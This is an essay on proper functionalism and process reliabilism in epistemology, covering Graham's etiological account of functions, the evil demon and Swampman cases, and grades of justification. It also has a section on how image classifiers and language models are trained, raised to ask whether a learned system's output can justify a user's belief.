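# Proper function, normal conditions and justified reliance on the outputs of learned systems

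## When does the way a belief was formed justify it?

Justification is a central subject of epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge and belief. A belief is justified when someone holds it on a basis that tends to lead to the truth. A belief can be true without being justified, as when someone correctly guesses a stranger's birthday. It can also be justified but false, as when a doctor correctly reads a good test on one of the rare days when the test is wrong.

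Proper functionalism is a family of theories about when beliefs have this kind of standing. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Proper Functionalism*, they all hold that this standing depends heavily on whether properly functioning cognitive faculties formed the belief. Peter Graham (2019), in *Why Should Warrant Persist in Demon Worlds?*, defends a theory of this family for perceptual beliefs. He starts from process reliabilism, an older and simpler theory, because he thinks it makes clear how justification is linked to truth, which its rivals leave a mystery.

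### Process reliabilism

Alvin Goldman's *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979) compares ways of forming beliefs. Hardly anyone would call a belief justified if it came from wishful thinking, guesswork or hasty generalisation, but most people would if it came from ordinary perception, memory or good reasoning. Goldman's explanation is that the first group of processes leads to error much of the time, while the second mostly leads to truth. He concluded that a belief is justified when the process that formed it tends to produce true beliefs, a theory known as process reliabilism.

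Suppose Jones believes he has just seen a mountain goat. If he only glimpsed the animal from far away, his belief has a little justification. It has more if he got a good look from 30 yards. Goldman traces the difference to reliability, since hasty looks at distant things go wrong more often than long looks at near ones. The process need not be perfect, so Jones can have a justified belief and still be wrong. Goldman doesn't specify exactly how reliable it must be, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) puts the threshold well above one half and short of certainty.

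Goldman's theory looks at what caused a belief because the belief's content alone does not determine whether it is justified. Goldman imagines Nelson, who believes a very complicated mathematical truth as a result of muddled reasoning. A mathematical truth could not have been false, but Nelson's belief in it is still unjustified because of how he formed it.

Good reasoning from false premises will often lead to a false conclusion, and this isn't a fault in the reasoning. So Goldman requires only that processes like reasoning and memory be conditionally reliable, meaning that they yield mostly true beliefs when the beliefs fed into them are true. A conclusion reached by conditionally reliable reasoning is justified if the premises were justified.

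A harder problem is deciding which process formed a belief. Only a repeatable type of process has a success rate, and the formation of any single belief belongs to many types. When Smith looks out of his window on a sunny afternoon and believes there is a maple tree outside, he is using vision, vision of trees, and vision of maples in bright light, each with its own success rate. Epistemologists call this the generality problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy surveys several proposed solutions, none of which has won general agreement.

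Justification of this kind can also be lost. Alice sees a red vase in good light and believes that it is red. A friend then tells her that the vase is white and that a red lamp is shining on it. Even if the friend is mistaken, Alice is no longer justified in believing that the vase is red just because it looks red. The friend's remark is a defeater, information that removes or weakens the justification a belief would otherwise have. To allow for defeaters, Goldman required that the believer have no other reliable process available that would have stopped her from holding the belief if she had used it. Later writers found counterexamples to this requirement, but nearly everyone in the debate accepts that defeaters exist.

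Nothing so far requires Jones to know that his eyesight is reliable, or to be able to defend what he believes, and Goldman explicitly rejects such a requirement. Someone who learned a fact from excellent evidence can still be justified in believing it after she has forgotten the evidence and can no longer answer a sceptic. For the same reason, process reliabilism counts young children and animals as having justified beliefs. A two-year-old who sees a dog in the garden cannot cite the quality of the light or the past record of her eyes, but on this theory her belief is justified because she formed it through perception, which is reliable. The same is true of a cat that sees its bowl. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilism* gives the stock example of a similar adult skill, the chicken-sexer who sorts male chicks from female ones with great success without knowing how.

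The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Entitlement* reports an objection to this view from the philosopher Michael Williams. He argues that if a challenge can take away a person's right to a belief, then having that right must involve being able to answer the challenge. Most small children could not do so, and would seem to lose their right to many beliefs about what they see and remember. Some philosophers accept that result. It seems hard to accept, because a child who sees a dog forms her belief about it in as good a way as her parent does. Williams describes the ability to defend a belief to somebody else, which is worth having but is different from having a right to the belief.

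### "Warrant", "entitlement" and "justification"

Part of that dispute is about words. In *The New Evil Demon Problem at 40*, Graham distinguishes two senses of "justification". The narrow sense concerns giving reasons for a belief. The broad sense is whatever property of a belief provides a good route to truth and knowledge, and the beliefs of children and animals can have it. Graham usually calls the broad sense "warrant", and he treats "warrant" and "justification" as interchangeable.

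Other authors use the same terms differently. Alvin Plantinga, the best-known proper functionalist, uses "warrant" for whatever turns a true belief into knowledge. False beliefs never have warrant in his sense, though they can in Graham's, and this difference matters a good deal for a debate about people whose beliefs are nearly all false. Tyler Burge, on whose work Graham draws, divides warrant into "justification", where the believer has reasons, and "entitlement", where the warrant needs none, as in ordinary perception. Fred Dretske also writes of entitlement, but he bases it on certain beliefs being irresistible: "We have a right to accept what we are powerless to reject." In many earlier papers, Graham used "entitlement" for what he now regards as the lowest of several grades of warrant.

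"Justification" here has a broad sense that covers what Graham calls "warrant" and what he used to call "entitlement". A belief can be justified in this sense even if it is false or the believer can't give reasons for it.

### The new evil demon problem

How reliable a process is depends on where it operates. Vision, for example, is less reliable in fog than in daylight. Stewart Cohen saw that an extreme case of this raises a problem for reliabilism, and he first published the problem with Keith Lehrer in 1983. The case is the deceiving demon, which Descartes had imagined in order to ask whether anyone knows anything about the outside world. Cohen asked whether the demon's victim has justified beliefs.

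Graham tells the story with a computer in place of the demon. Norma is an ordinary adult with normal eyesight, walking around a park and forming mostly true beliefs about what she sees. Vicki is her psychological duplicate in another possible world. Everything looks to Vicki exactly as it looks to Norma, but there is no park. Vicki is floating in a vat of nutrients while a supercomputer feeds signals to her senses. Almost everything she believes about her surroundings is false, and she cannot find this out.

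According to simple process reliabilism, a belief is justified if the process that formed it tends to produce true beliefs in the believer's current circumstances. Norma's perception meets this standard and Vicki's does not, so only Norma's beliefs are justified. Many people find it very hard to accept that Vicki's beliefs are unjustified. She is not guessing or engaging in wishful thinking. She has no defeater, since nothing in her experience hints at the vat, and she responds to that experience just as Norma does. If Norma is doing what a believer ought to do, it seems that Vicki is too.

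Internalists think Vicki's beliefs are justified, because they hold that justification depends entirely on the believer's mental states, and Vicki's match Norma's. Two internalists, John Pollock and Joseph Cruz, conclude that reliability has nothing to do with justification. But then it is unclear why anyone who wants the truth should care about having justified beliefs. Some reliabilists instead deny that Vicki's beliefs are justified at all. The difficulty is that it is attractive to think both that justification should be a good route to truth and that Vicki should have it.

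Graham answers that Vicki's beliefs are justified because her perceptual system still works as it did when it acquired the function of reliably forming true beliefs, even though she is no longer in the circumstances in which it acquired that function.

### How training makes a learned system

Graham writes about the beliefs of humans and animals. People also form beliefs by reading the output of learned systems, which are programs whose behaviour comes from adjusting numbers using data rather than from rules written by a programmer. Such a system has a history that shaped how it works, so something like Graham's account may apply to it, depending on what that history consists of.

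An image classifier is a simple case. It takes in a photograph as a grid of numbers and outputs a probability for each label on a fixed list, such as "mountain goat", "sheep" and "dog". It computes these probabilities through a long chain of arithmetic that uses the model's parameters, which are often many millions of numbers. The parameters typically start at random values, and the output is useless at that stage.

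Training changes the parameters. The developers collect training data, here photographs that people have labelled correctly, and choose a training objective, a quantity that training will push up or down. A common choice for classifiers is a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right label. If the model gives "mountain goat" a probability of 0.9 for a photograph of a mountain goat, the penalty is about 0.1. At a probability of 0.5 it is about 0.7, and at 0.01 it is about 4.6, so confident mistakes get the largest penalties. For each small batch of photographs, the training program calculates how the average penalty would change if each parameter were slightly larger, then moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the penalty. After many such steps, the model usually gives high probabilities to the right labels.

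A model might classify its training photographs correctly merely by having memorised them. Developers therefore keep some labelled photographs out of training and test the finished model on those. Suppose it gets 950 out of 1,000 right, a success rate of 95 per cent. The margin of error is about one and a half percentage points if the photographs are a random sample. This test directly measures the kind of tendency Goldman had in mind, provided that the test photographs stayed out of training and resemble the ones the model will meet later.

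The generality problem has practical consequences here. Suppose 900 of the held-out photographs are close-ups, of which the model gets 891 right, and 100 show distant animals, of which it gets 59 right. The overall rate is still 95 per cent, but the model is right on 99 per cent of close-ups and 59 per cent of distant animals. Someone with a blurred picture of a distant goat needs the lower figure.

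After training and testing, the developers release the model, typically with its parameters fixed. Users' photographs may differ from the training data in lighting, camera, season or species. Distribution shift is a difference between the cases a model was trained on and the cases it is used on. If the developers drew the test photographs from the same collection as the training photographs, as is common, the held-out score doesn't measure how well the model performs under such a shift.

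A language model goes through a similar process with text. The program splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model gives a probability for every token that might come next. In the first and longest stage of training, the penalty is again the negative logarithm of a probability, here the one the model gave to the token that actually came next. No one has to label the text, because the next token is already in it. Developers then usually train the model further on examples of good responses, and on rewards based on people's ratings of its answers or automatic checks of whether an answer is correct. They test how well it predicts held-out text and how often it correctly answers sets of questions with known answers. In use, the program picks a token according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats until the reply is complete.

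Suppose Jones photographs his goat, sees on his phone that the classifier has labelled it "mountain goat", and believes the label. He knows nothing about the model's parameters, objective or test score, much as a child knows nothing about how her eyes work. His own eyesight may work perfectly, but he uses it only to read the screen, and his belief about the animal on the hillside depends on the model. If a process can justify beliefs because of how it came to work, can a trained model's output justify Jones's belief?

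## How does a process acquire a proper function, and how much history does that take?

Graham's answer to the case of Vicki works only if her perceptual system has the function of reliably forming true beliefs. A thermometer has a function because someone made it for a purpose, but it is harder to see how eyes and brains could have functions if nobody designed them. The usual answer is that natural selection gave them their functions. In *Warrant, functions, history* (2014), Graham argues that natural selection is only one of several sources of functions, and that some of the others take very little time.

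### Wright's analysis

"Function" here means what a thing is for. A heart pumps blood and makes a rhythmic noise with equal regularity, but only pumping is its function. Noses warm the air and hold up glasses, yet nobody thinks people have noses in order to hold up glasses. A theory of functions has to explain this difference by something other than regularity.

The philosopher Larry Wright proposed in 1973 that the explanation lies in history. On his analysis, Z is a function of X if and only if:

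1. X does Z;
2. X is there because it does Z.

People have hearts because hearts pump blood, but they don't have hearts because hearts make a noise. For the second condition to hold there must be a feedback mechanism, which is some process through which a thing's effects cause it to exist or to go on existing. An effect that helps to explain in this way why a thing exists or persists is an etiological function. ("Etiology" means the study of causes.)

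A badly malformed heart can't pump blood, so it fails both of Wright's conditions, but it is still supposed to pump blood. Graham deals with this problem by distinguishing a type of thing from its tokens, the individual instances of the type. Hearts as a type exist because past hearts pumped blood. A malformed heart belongs to that type, so it has the function even though it can't perform it. The distinction also removes an apparent problem about time in Wright's second condition, because the pumping of earlier hearts explains why the present heart exists, not the pumping it will do.

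Mark Bedau found a harder case in an example from Richard Dawkins. Some clay crystals build dams in streams. Sediment settles on a crystal in layers that copy its pattern, and the layers pile up into a dam of new crystals that stops the stream from washing the clay away. The crystals are there because they build dams, so building dams is their function on Wright's analysis. But it seems to be just something the crystals do, and a crystal that failed to build a dam wouldn't be defective.

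Graham's solution, which he takes from Peter McLaughlin and several earlier writers, is to add a benefit condition. Pumping blood does an animal good. Building a dam does the crystals no good, because nothing is good or bad for a crystal. The result is a definition with three clauses. Z is a function of X in a system S if and only if:

1. X does Z in S;
2. Z benefits S;
3. X exists in S because Z benefits S.

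The last clause excludes accidental benefits. Noses are useful for holding up glasses, but that isn't why people have them. Under this definition, a perceptual system has the function of reliably forming true beliefs if it reliably forms them, this benefits the animal, and the animal has the system because of that benefit.

Graham did not include the benefit condition in his earlier work, and he acknowledges that adding it has a drawback. Anyone who hopes to explain functions in purely scientific terms must now explain benefit in those terms too, which he doesn't attempt. This omission matters little for animals, since it is usually clear enough what is good for them, but it matters more for anything that isn't alive.

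### Normal functioning and normal conditions

The history that gives a thing its function also determines how it is supposed to work. A full explanation of why animals have hearts would include how past hearts pumped blood, by beating regularly, and the circumstances in which they did so, such as being inside a chest and connected to blood vessels. On Graham's account, a thing functions normally when it works the way it did when it acquired its function. Normal conditions are the circumstances in which it acquired that function, along with relevantly similar ones, and they include conditions inside the body as well as outside it.

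Suppose a surgeon removes a patient's heart, places it in a dish and stimulates it with wires so that it beats as it should. No blood passes through it. The heart is functioning normally, but it isn't fulfilling its function, because a dish doesn't provide normal conditions for a heart.

A heart can therefore do well in three ways: by fulfilling its function, by functioning normally, and by fulfilling its function because it is functioning normally. Graham calls these standards functional norms. A heart can meet them without anyone having to know or follow a rule. On his view, the basic kind of justification depends on normal functioning, not on fulfilling the function.

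Normal functioning is closely tied to success because it is defined as the way of working that produced the beneficial effect. If hearts that beat regularly had not pumped blood often enough, pumping blood would not have become their function.

How often something must succeed at an effect for that effect to be its function depends on the case. Graham (2023), in *Proper Functionalism and the Organizational Theory of Functions*, compares hearts with sperm. Sperm have the function of fertilising eggs even though perhaps one in a billion does so. A heart has to pump all the time, and natural selection favoured reliable hearts over less reliable ones, so he describes the heart's function as pumping blood reliably.

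A way of forming beliefs could have the function of forming true beliefs without having the function of forming them reliably. Suppose an animal believes that a predator is near whenever it hears a rustle. It is nearly always wrong, but it may survive because of the few times it is right. Graham holds that justification requires the function of forming true beliefs reliably, so it isn't enough for him that true beliefs sometimes helped a process to persist.

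### Functions that come from a designer

A designed object gets its function from somebody's intentions. Planes are supposed to fly because their builders meant them to, and their design determines how they are supposed to work. A design function doesn't depend on success. Inventors have built many machines that never did what they were meant to do, but those machines still had a purpose.

Etiological "functions entail past success", as Graham puts it. If no heart had ever pumped blood, pumping blood could not be the function of hearts. A heart can therefore fail to perform this function only if it or earlier hearts have pumped blood.

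This affects what we can infer when something is working properly. A flying machine can work exactly as its inventor planned, in the weather the inventor had in mind, and never leave the ground. The inventor chose the purpose, the plan and the intended conditions, and nothing guarantees that the plan will achieve the purpose. An etiological function does provide that guarantee, because working normally in normal conditions means working in a way that has already succeeded often enough. So a process with the etiological function of reliably forming true beliefs must have a record of doing so, whereas a process with only the design function of forming true beliefs need only have had a designer who wanted it to form them.

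In Plantinga's version of proper functionalism, faculties work properly when they work according to a "design plan". He leaves open at first whether God or evolution supplied the plan, but his examples are mostly artefacts such as radios and aeroplanes, and he ends up arguing that only conscious design can produce functions. Because a plan can be bad, he also requires a good one, which, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, means that beliefs formed according to it in the right environment are likely to be true. Graham doesn't need to add this condition, because a process can't acquire the function he requires without a record of reliability.

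### Selection, repair and learning

The three-clause definition doesn't mention evolution. Any mechanism will do, as long as a past benefit explains why the thing exists or persists.

Natural selection is the best-known way to acquire a proper function. Graham imagines a population of beetles, half green and half brown, living on a leafy green plant. Birds find the brown ones easily and eat them. Because beetles inherit their colour, nearly all of them are green after enough generations, and their colour now has the function of camouflage. Biologists call this directional selection because it changes how common a trait is. In animals that breed as slowly as humans, it often takes a very long time.

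Selection can also keep a trait common, which biologists call maintenance selection. Most mutations are harmful, and in every generation the animals that carry them tend to die young or have fewer offspring, so the ordinary version of the trait remains the most common. Graham concludes that if humans had appeared out of nothing a generation ago, maintenance selection would already be giving functions to their organs.

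Bodily repair can give an organ a function within a single lifetime. A heart pumps blood, which helps keep the body alive, and the living body repairs and replaces the heart's cells. Someone's heart is there today partly because it pumped blood last year. McLaughlin proposed this as a feedback mechanism in its own right, with earlier cycles of one organ taking the place of earlier generations. Repair and natural selection usually give an organ the same function, but not always. A mule's organs keep it alive but do nothing for reproduction, because mules are sterile. Swimming upstream to spawn benefits the species but not the individual salmon, which dies afterwards.

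A process can also acquire a proper function through learning. Graham recalls learning to tie his shoes as a small child. His parents moved his fingers, he got one part partially right and made a mess of the rest, and over time it became effortless. Psychologists have long noticed that trial-and-error learning resembles natural selection. A learner's behaviour varies, partly because the situation prompts different attempts and partly because nobody makes a movement exactly the same way twice. Some attempts bring rewards and others bring frustration, which changes the learner's nervous system so that successful movements become more likely in similar situations.

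The three clauses apply to this case. Some structure in the child's brain enables him to tie his shoes. Tying them benefits him because they stay on, he doesn't trip, and his parents praise him. He has the structure because of those benefits, so its function is to tie shoes. This is so whether he set out to learn the skill or picked it up without noticing.

The same reasoning should apply to learned ways of forming beliefs. Suppose a chicken-sexer learned the job from a trainer who corrected every mistake. Her way of telling the chicks apart persists because it gave right answers, which benefited her. It would then have the function of reliably forming true beliefs about the sex of chicks, even though none of her ancestors had the skill.

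People also learn some things on the first attempt, without trial and error. To explain how these skills get functions, Graham borrows the idea of a derived function from Ruth Millikan, one of the founders of the etiological theory. The general ability to learn has its own function, which is to adapt an animal to surroundings too unpredictable for evolution to prepare it for. For example, birds that nest on crowded beaches need to learn to recognise their chicks, while birds that nest on cliff ledges don't, because they hardly ever deal with other birds' chicks. When the ability to learn produces a new skill, that skill gets a function derived from the general ability. Skills learned by trial and error get their functions both from their own successes and from the ability to learn.

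Derived functions weaken the link between function and past success. The general ability to learn has a record of success, but a skill learned in a single attempt has no record yet and may not work. If such a skill is a way of forming beliefs, its derived function is much weaker evidence of reliability than a function acquired through feedback on the skill itself.

### Functions without ancestors

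For many years Graham relied on the selected-effects theory, according to which a trait's functions are the effects that natural selection favoured in its ancestors. By 2023 he thought the theory was too narrow and discussed two alternatives that don't require ancestors.

Justin Garson's generalized selected-effects theory requires selection but not reproduction. A function of a trait is an activity that helped it either to reproduce more than rival traits in a population or to outlast them. His main example is the brain's large population of neurons, which have different effects and don't reproduce. Some survive because of what they do, the brain prunes away others, and neuroscientists talk about the functions of the survivors. Garson argues, and Graham agrees, that outlasting rivals explains why a trait is present just as well as outbreeding them does, so if one gives rise to functions,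 the other should too. The theory also easily covers trial and error, as when the child tries several ways of moving his fingers and keeps the one that works.

Garson's definition requires a population of variants and something that retains some of them over others. It doesn't mention benefit, so the clay crystals seem to have functions after all. If some crystals in a stream build dams and stay while others wash away, then building dams helped the first kind outlast the second. Someone who accepts Garson's definition would have to explain why the crystals aren't a population in the relevant sense, or accept that they have functions.

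Graham now prefers the organizational theory, which drops selection as well. The theory starts from what living things are like. An organism has an inside and an outside and takes in energy from its surroundings. Its various parts keep the whole organism going, and the organism in turn repairs its parts. On this theory, F is a function of a trait T in a system S if and only if:

1. S is a self-organizing system with differentiated parts;
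2. T did F in S;
3. by doing F in the past, T contributed to S's maintaining itself;
4. T persists in S now at least partly for that reason.

A single heart in a single body can meet these conditions without ancestors or competitors, once the loop has run regularly enough not to be an accident. The theory is still etiological, because the heart's function depends on what that heart has already done. It keeps the older theory's concepts of past success, normal functioning and normal conditions.

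The organizational theory also makes the idea of benefit more definite by defining it as a contribution to the system's own maintenance. That seems to exclude the clay dam, which doesn't have different parts that keep each other going. But it is less clear that the theory covers every learned skill. Tying laces may prevent a fall, but many other skills do little to keep anyone alive. Garson's theory handles those skills better, and Graham appeals to it when he discusses functions that come from learning.

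Neither theory restricts functions to products of evolution. Graham points out that, on the organizational theory as he states it, the parts of an android (such as Data in *Star Trek*) or a society (such as the population of South Korea) could have functions if the android or society is a self-organizing system in the required sense.

### Swampman

The standard objection to proper functionalism uses a story that Donald Davidson told in 1987. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp and destroys Davidson, who is standing nearby. By chance, it also rearranges the tree's molecules into an exact duplicate of him, called Swampman, who walks and talks just as Davidson would have. Swampman has no ancestors and no designer. Davidson used the story to discuss what thoughts are about, and Ernest Sosa turned it against proper functionalism in 1993.

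*In Defense of Proper Functionalism* (Kenneth Boyce and Andrew Moon, 2016) quotes Sosa's claim that Swampman could have warranted beliefs "not long after creation if not right away". Sanford Goldberg argues that Swampman's beliefs are so like anybody else's that it would be an unhappy result if his were unjustified and everyone else's justified. David Copp makes a similar point about the whole species. He thinks the same ways of forming beliefs would be good ones even if humans had suddenly appeared out of thin air, so epistemology shouldn't depend on how humans evolved.

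Graham replies that these objections assume functions can come only from God or evolution. Swampman's heart starts pumping at once, which keeps him alive and so helps to maintain the heart. If he can perceive and remember, he can also learn by trial and error. His organs and capacities have no functions when he is created, but many acquire them before long. Graham can therefore agree that Swampman soon has justified beliefs.

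Graham denies that Swampman's beliefs are as good as Davidson's when Swampman first comes into existence. Swampman seems to remember a childhood he never had. Davidson's knowledge of the world comes from things he saw and people he talked to, but Swampman has never seen anything or talked to anyone. He also hasn't done the reasoning that led Davidson to some of the beliefs they share. Even his first perceptual beliefs lack the usual cause. When Davidson sees a red ball rolling down a hill, light from the ball enters his eyes and causes an experience, which causes his belief. At the first instant no light has yet entered Swampman's eyes, so his matching belief can't have come about this way.

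These points are convincing but have little to do with functions. Process reliabilism gives the same results, because no reliable process produced any of those beliefs. The point about perception also applies only to the first instant. A moment later, light from the ball has reached Swampman's eyes and caused a new belief through a process just like Davidson's. This belief is justified under process reliabilism, but on Graham's account it is justified only if Swampman's visual system already has a function, and a single glance hardly seems enough to give it one.

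Graham thinks intuitions about this short interval are unsteady, or should be. He suggests that the regular interactions that make Swampman's beliefs seem justified may also give Swampman's capacities their functions. He also doubts that Swampman has any beliefs to begin with. According to many philosophers of mind, a mental state can be about something only if its owner has the right kind of connection with the world, and a newly created Swampman has no connections at all. Graham calls this the consensus in the philosophy of mind, but Boyce and Moon say that many philosophers in both fields think Swampman would have beliefs.

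Some of the objection's force may come from how people ordinarily judge whether a body is healthy. According to *Swampman goes to the doctor*, evolutionary history is central to theories of what a medical disorder is, but its relevance is less obvious in everyday medical practice. Suppose Swampman appears with one blind eye. A doctor would presumably call the eye defective without asking where he came from. On an etiological theory, it's hard to explain how the eye could be defective, because it has never helped him see and has no ancestors that did. His good eye may soon acquire a function, which the blind eye would then share because it is the same type of eye, but on his first day neither eye has a function.

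### Do functions add anything to reliability?

In *Swampman* (2018), Jeff Tolly argues that the case leaves proper functionalists with a dilemma, which he takes from James Taylor. If they deny that Swampman's beliefs have warrant, their theory conflicts with what many people find obvious. If they find some way for Swampman to function properly, proper function no longer seems to explain anything that reliability doesn't. Tolly uses "warrant" in Plantinga's sense, which is tied to knowledge, and he takes no position on theories of justification. But the dilemma is easy to adapt to Graham, who holds that Swampman acquires functions at about the time he begins to perceive things reliably.

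Tolly makes two points that apply to Graham in particular. First, if having mostly true beliefs is itself a benefit, then every creature with a reliable way of forming beliefs automatically meets the benefit condition, so the condition adds nothing to reliability. Second, someone who thinks a new ability shouldn't yield knowledge straight away could require it to have a good enough track record, without mentioning functions.

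The point about benefit seems right but incomplete, because Graham's definition also requires the process to persist because of the benefit. A reliable and useful process might persist for some other reason. His account also differs from simple process reliabilism in the case of Vicki, whose perceptual system has the right function even though it is no longer reliable. So functions make a difference to his theory, even if the difference would not be noticeable in Swampman's first week. The suggestion about track records is harder to answer, because an etiological function consists largely in a record of past success.

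In an awkward case that combines the two stories, a duplicate of Vicki's brain comes into existence by chance and goes straight into a vat. Its experiences are supposedly the same as hers, but it has no functions and isn't reliable, so its beliefs would be unjustified while hers are justified. Graham avoids this conclusion by denying that a chance duplicate with no connection to a wider environment would have a mind. His treatment of the case therefore depends on a theory of mind as well as a theory of justification.

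Boyce and Moon respond to Swampman by attacking the intuition that he has knowledge. They think people have this intuition because they accept a general principle: if one person's belief has warrant in Plantinga's sense, and someone else comes to hold the same belief in the same way in a relevantly similar environment, then the second person's belief has warrant too.

Their counterexample relies on research showing that babies as young as four months can predict where a moving object will reappear after it has passed behind something. Boyce and Moon take this to show that babies know, without having learned it, that hidden objects continue to exist. Billy is a human baby with a genetic defect that makes him believe a red ball has ceased to exist when he sees it go behind a screen. Zork is a baby from another planet, where certain red spheres vanish as soon as an observer looks away, and babies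 of his species naturally believe that they have vanished. If Billy and Zork watch one of these spheres pass behind a screen on Zork's planet, both correctly believe that it is gone, and the physical processes behind their beliefs are exactly alike. Boyce and Moon think that Zork knows the sphere is gone, while Billy is right only by accident. If so, the principle is false and can't be used to show that Swampman has knowledge.

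Boyce and Moon (2023) report in *An Explanationist Defense of Proper Functionalism* that Tolly questions the verdict on Billy. In an earlier version of the story, Billy is still on Earth, in a laboratory where scientists use a laser to destroy every red ball that goes behind his screen. If the scientists will release him in a week, he will soon make mistakes about red balls everywhere, and it seems clear that he doesn't know. If they will keep him there for life, Tolly finds it much less obvious that he lacks knowledge. This suggests that the intuition about Billy depends on reliability rather than proper function.

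Boyce and Moon answer with the case of Sally, a healthy baby living at home. In a week the same scientists will abduct her and keep her in such a laboratory for the rest of her life. Today she sees a red ball roll behind the couch and believes it still exists. Her way of forming beliefs will soon be as unreliable as Billy's would be after his release, but she seems to know where the ball is. So future unreliability can't be the whole reason for denying that Billy knows. Still, they admit they are more inclined to credit Billy with knowledge if he will never leave the laboratory, as Tolly's explanation predicts. Intuitions about these babies don't seem firm enough to settle the matter.

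Another of Boyce and Moon's examples is more persuasive. Gloria has always found the clock in her room reliable. As a prank, her sister takes it down, spins the hands wildly and puts it back without looking. By luck the hands land on exactly the right time, and the clock keeps perfect time from then on. Three hours later Gloria looks at it and forms a true belief about the time. Yet she doesn't seem to know what time it is, because the clock is right only by luck. Boyce and Moon think that Swampman's faculties match the world by the same kind of luck, so they deny that he knows anything even hours after his creation.

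This doesn't contradict Graham, because he is discussing justification and they are discussing knowledge. Gloria's belief seems to be justified and true without being knowledge. Her clock also differs from Swampman's eyesight in that having been right earlier does nothing to keep the clock right now. Swampman's eyesight soon helps keep him alive, which helps explain why he still has it.

Boyce and Moon themselves welcome a suggestion of this kind from Graham about a case from Tolly. A child called Liz takes some hard blows to the eye sockets and can afterwards distinguish twice as many shades of colour as anyone else. Graham suggested that feedback might explain why the changes in her visual system persist, and that the altered system would then acquire a new function of forming true beliefs. If feedback can turn Liz's lucky injury into a properly functioning ability, it is hard to see why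 it couldn't eventually do the same for Swampman.

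## Why would a well-functioning process justify beliefs even where it is no longer reliable?

Vicki's perceptual system has the function of reliably forming true beliefs, and in the vat it still works as it did when it acquired that function. But her beliefs there are nearly all false, much as a heart beating steadily in a surgeon's dish works well without keeping anyone alive. So Graham has to explain why a process that works well gives a belief some justification even where it no longer leads to the truth.

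### Accurate, adroit and apt

Graham's three functional norms closely match three terms from Ernest Sosa, who assesses beliefs as one might assess an archer's shots. A shot is accurate if it hits the target, adroit if it comes from a reliable skill, and apt if it hits the target because of that skill. A belief hits its target by being true. Suppose one gust of wind blows a skilful shot off course and another blows it back. The shot is accurate and adroit, but it isn't apt, because it hit the target by luck. Graham matches accuracy with function fulfilment, adroitness with normal functioning, and aptness with function fulfilment that results from normal functioning.

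Sosa's scheme and the functional one differ over where the target comes from. Sosa defines a skill as a disposition to produce an effect that somebody wants or values, or that is worth wanting. Sugar reliably dissolves in water, but it has no skill at dissolving. If having an aim requires being able to think about it, Sosa's scheme leaves out hearts and perhaps many animals. Functional norms still apply to them, because a thing's history sets the standard.

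A functional norm, an idea Graham takes from Burge, is a level of performance that is in some way adequate for fulfilling a function. Philosophers usually use "norm" to mean a rule that people can state, teach, follow and break. A social norm, for example, exists only because enough members of a group have it in mind and expect others to keep to it. Graham accepts that there are rules for believers, such as how long to keep investigating or how to weigh objections, but he denies that justification consists in following them. A chimpanzee can be justified in believing what it sees without being able to think about evidence, truth or rules. This argument won't persuade someone like Michael Williams, who ties the right to a belief to the ability to defend it, but it should persuade anyone who already agrees that animals and small children have justified beliefs.

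Graham chooses normal functioning from the three norms because he thinks justification can continue outside normal conditions. A process can still function normally there, but it can usually fulfil its function only by luck. If justification required fulfilment, a believer would lose it as soon as she left normal conditions, even if she couldn't tell that she had left them. He is assuming here that he is right about people like Vicki, which he still needs to argue for separately.

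### Five grades of justification

Graham does not claim that Vicki's beliefs are as good as they could be. He distinguishes five grades of justification, which he builds from these clauses:

1. The belief rests on a process that the believer acquired in a normal way and that is functioning normally.
2. The process has the function of reliably forming true beliefs.
3. The process does reliably form true beliefs when it functions normally in normal conditions.
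4. The process is in normal conditions now.
5. The belief is true, and it is true because the process is functioning normally in normal conditions.
6. The process is safe in the present circumstances, meaning that the believer would not easily form a false belief by using it there.

A belief has grade one if it meets clauses 1 to 3. Grades two, three and four add clauses 4, 5 and 6 in turn. For grade five, Graham replaces clause 6 with a requirement that the belief is immune to error. He words this requirement in two ways, as truth in all possible worlds and as truth in all possible worlds where the process produces the belief.

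Jones's belief that he has seen a mountain goat can illustrate all five. Suppose somebody puts Jones in a vat like Vicki's during the night, and the next morning he seems to see a goat on a hillside. His visual system works normally and has the right function, but it isn't in normal conditions, so his belief has only grade one.

Suppose Jones really is on the hillside, in good light, with a clear view of a white animal 30 yards away. The animal is a sheep that looks remarkably like a mountain goat. His belief that there is a mountain goat in front of him is false but has grade two, since a process can be reliable in normal conditions without being infallible. If a real mountain goat were standing out of sight behind the sheep, the belief would be true, but only by luck. It would still have grade two, because clause 5 requires it to be true as a result of his seeing properly.

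If the animal is a goat and Jones recognises it, his belief has grade three. But if a film crew has covered the surrounding slopes with lifelike model goats and Jones happens to look at the only live one, his belief doesn't have grade four, because he could easily have looked at a model and formed a false belief. His belief would have grade four on an ordinary hillside.

Seeing a goat can never give Jones a grade five belief, because he could have the same experience with no goat there. His belief that he exists meets the clause for grade five, since he can't form it falsely. So does a correct arithmetical belief, because it is true in every possible world, but this reveals a problem with Graham's wording. Suppose a tired student works out that 17 times 23 is 391 but could easily have slipped and written 381. Her belief could not have been false, so it meets the clause for grade five, but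 it fails the clause for grade four because her method isn't safe. If grade five is supposed to be the highest grade, it should also keep clause 6.

The phrase "acquired in a normal way" in clause 1 deals with a case from Keith Lehrer. A man has a device surgically implanted in his head without his knowledge, and it gives him accurate beliefs about the temperature. The device may have a design function of detecting temperature, but Graham requires that the man acquired it in a way that gives it a function for him, and an operation doesn't do this. On Graham's own theory of functions, however, the device would seem to acquire the right function later if the accurate beliefs benefited the man and it remained in place for that reason, just as the changes in Liz's eyesight could.

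Graham first states clause 2 without the word "reliably" and then adds it. Burge imagines a rabbit whose perceptual system represents danger and is usually wrong, even in normal conditions. The system could still have the function of detecting danger, just as sperm have the function of fertilising eggs. Clause 3 would exclude the rabbit's beliefs, but only as an extra requirement unrelated to the system's function. Once reliability is part of an etiological function, clause 3 follows from clause 2, because a process could not have acquired that function without reliably forming true beliefs. Graham's argument about Vicki depends on this connection.

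The grades also show how two other proper functionalists are related. Plantinga's penultimate account has three parts:

- Properly working faculties form the belief in an environment suited to them.
- The part of the design plan that governs the belief aims at true beliefs.
- Beliefs formed under those conditions have a high statistical probability of being true.

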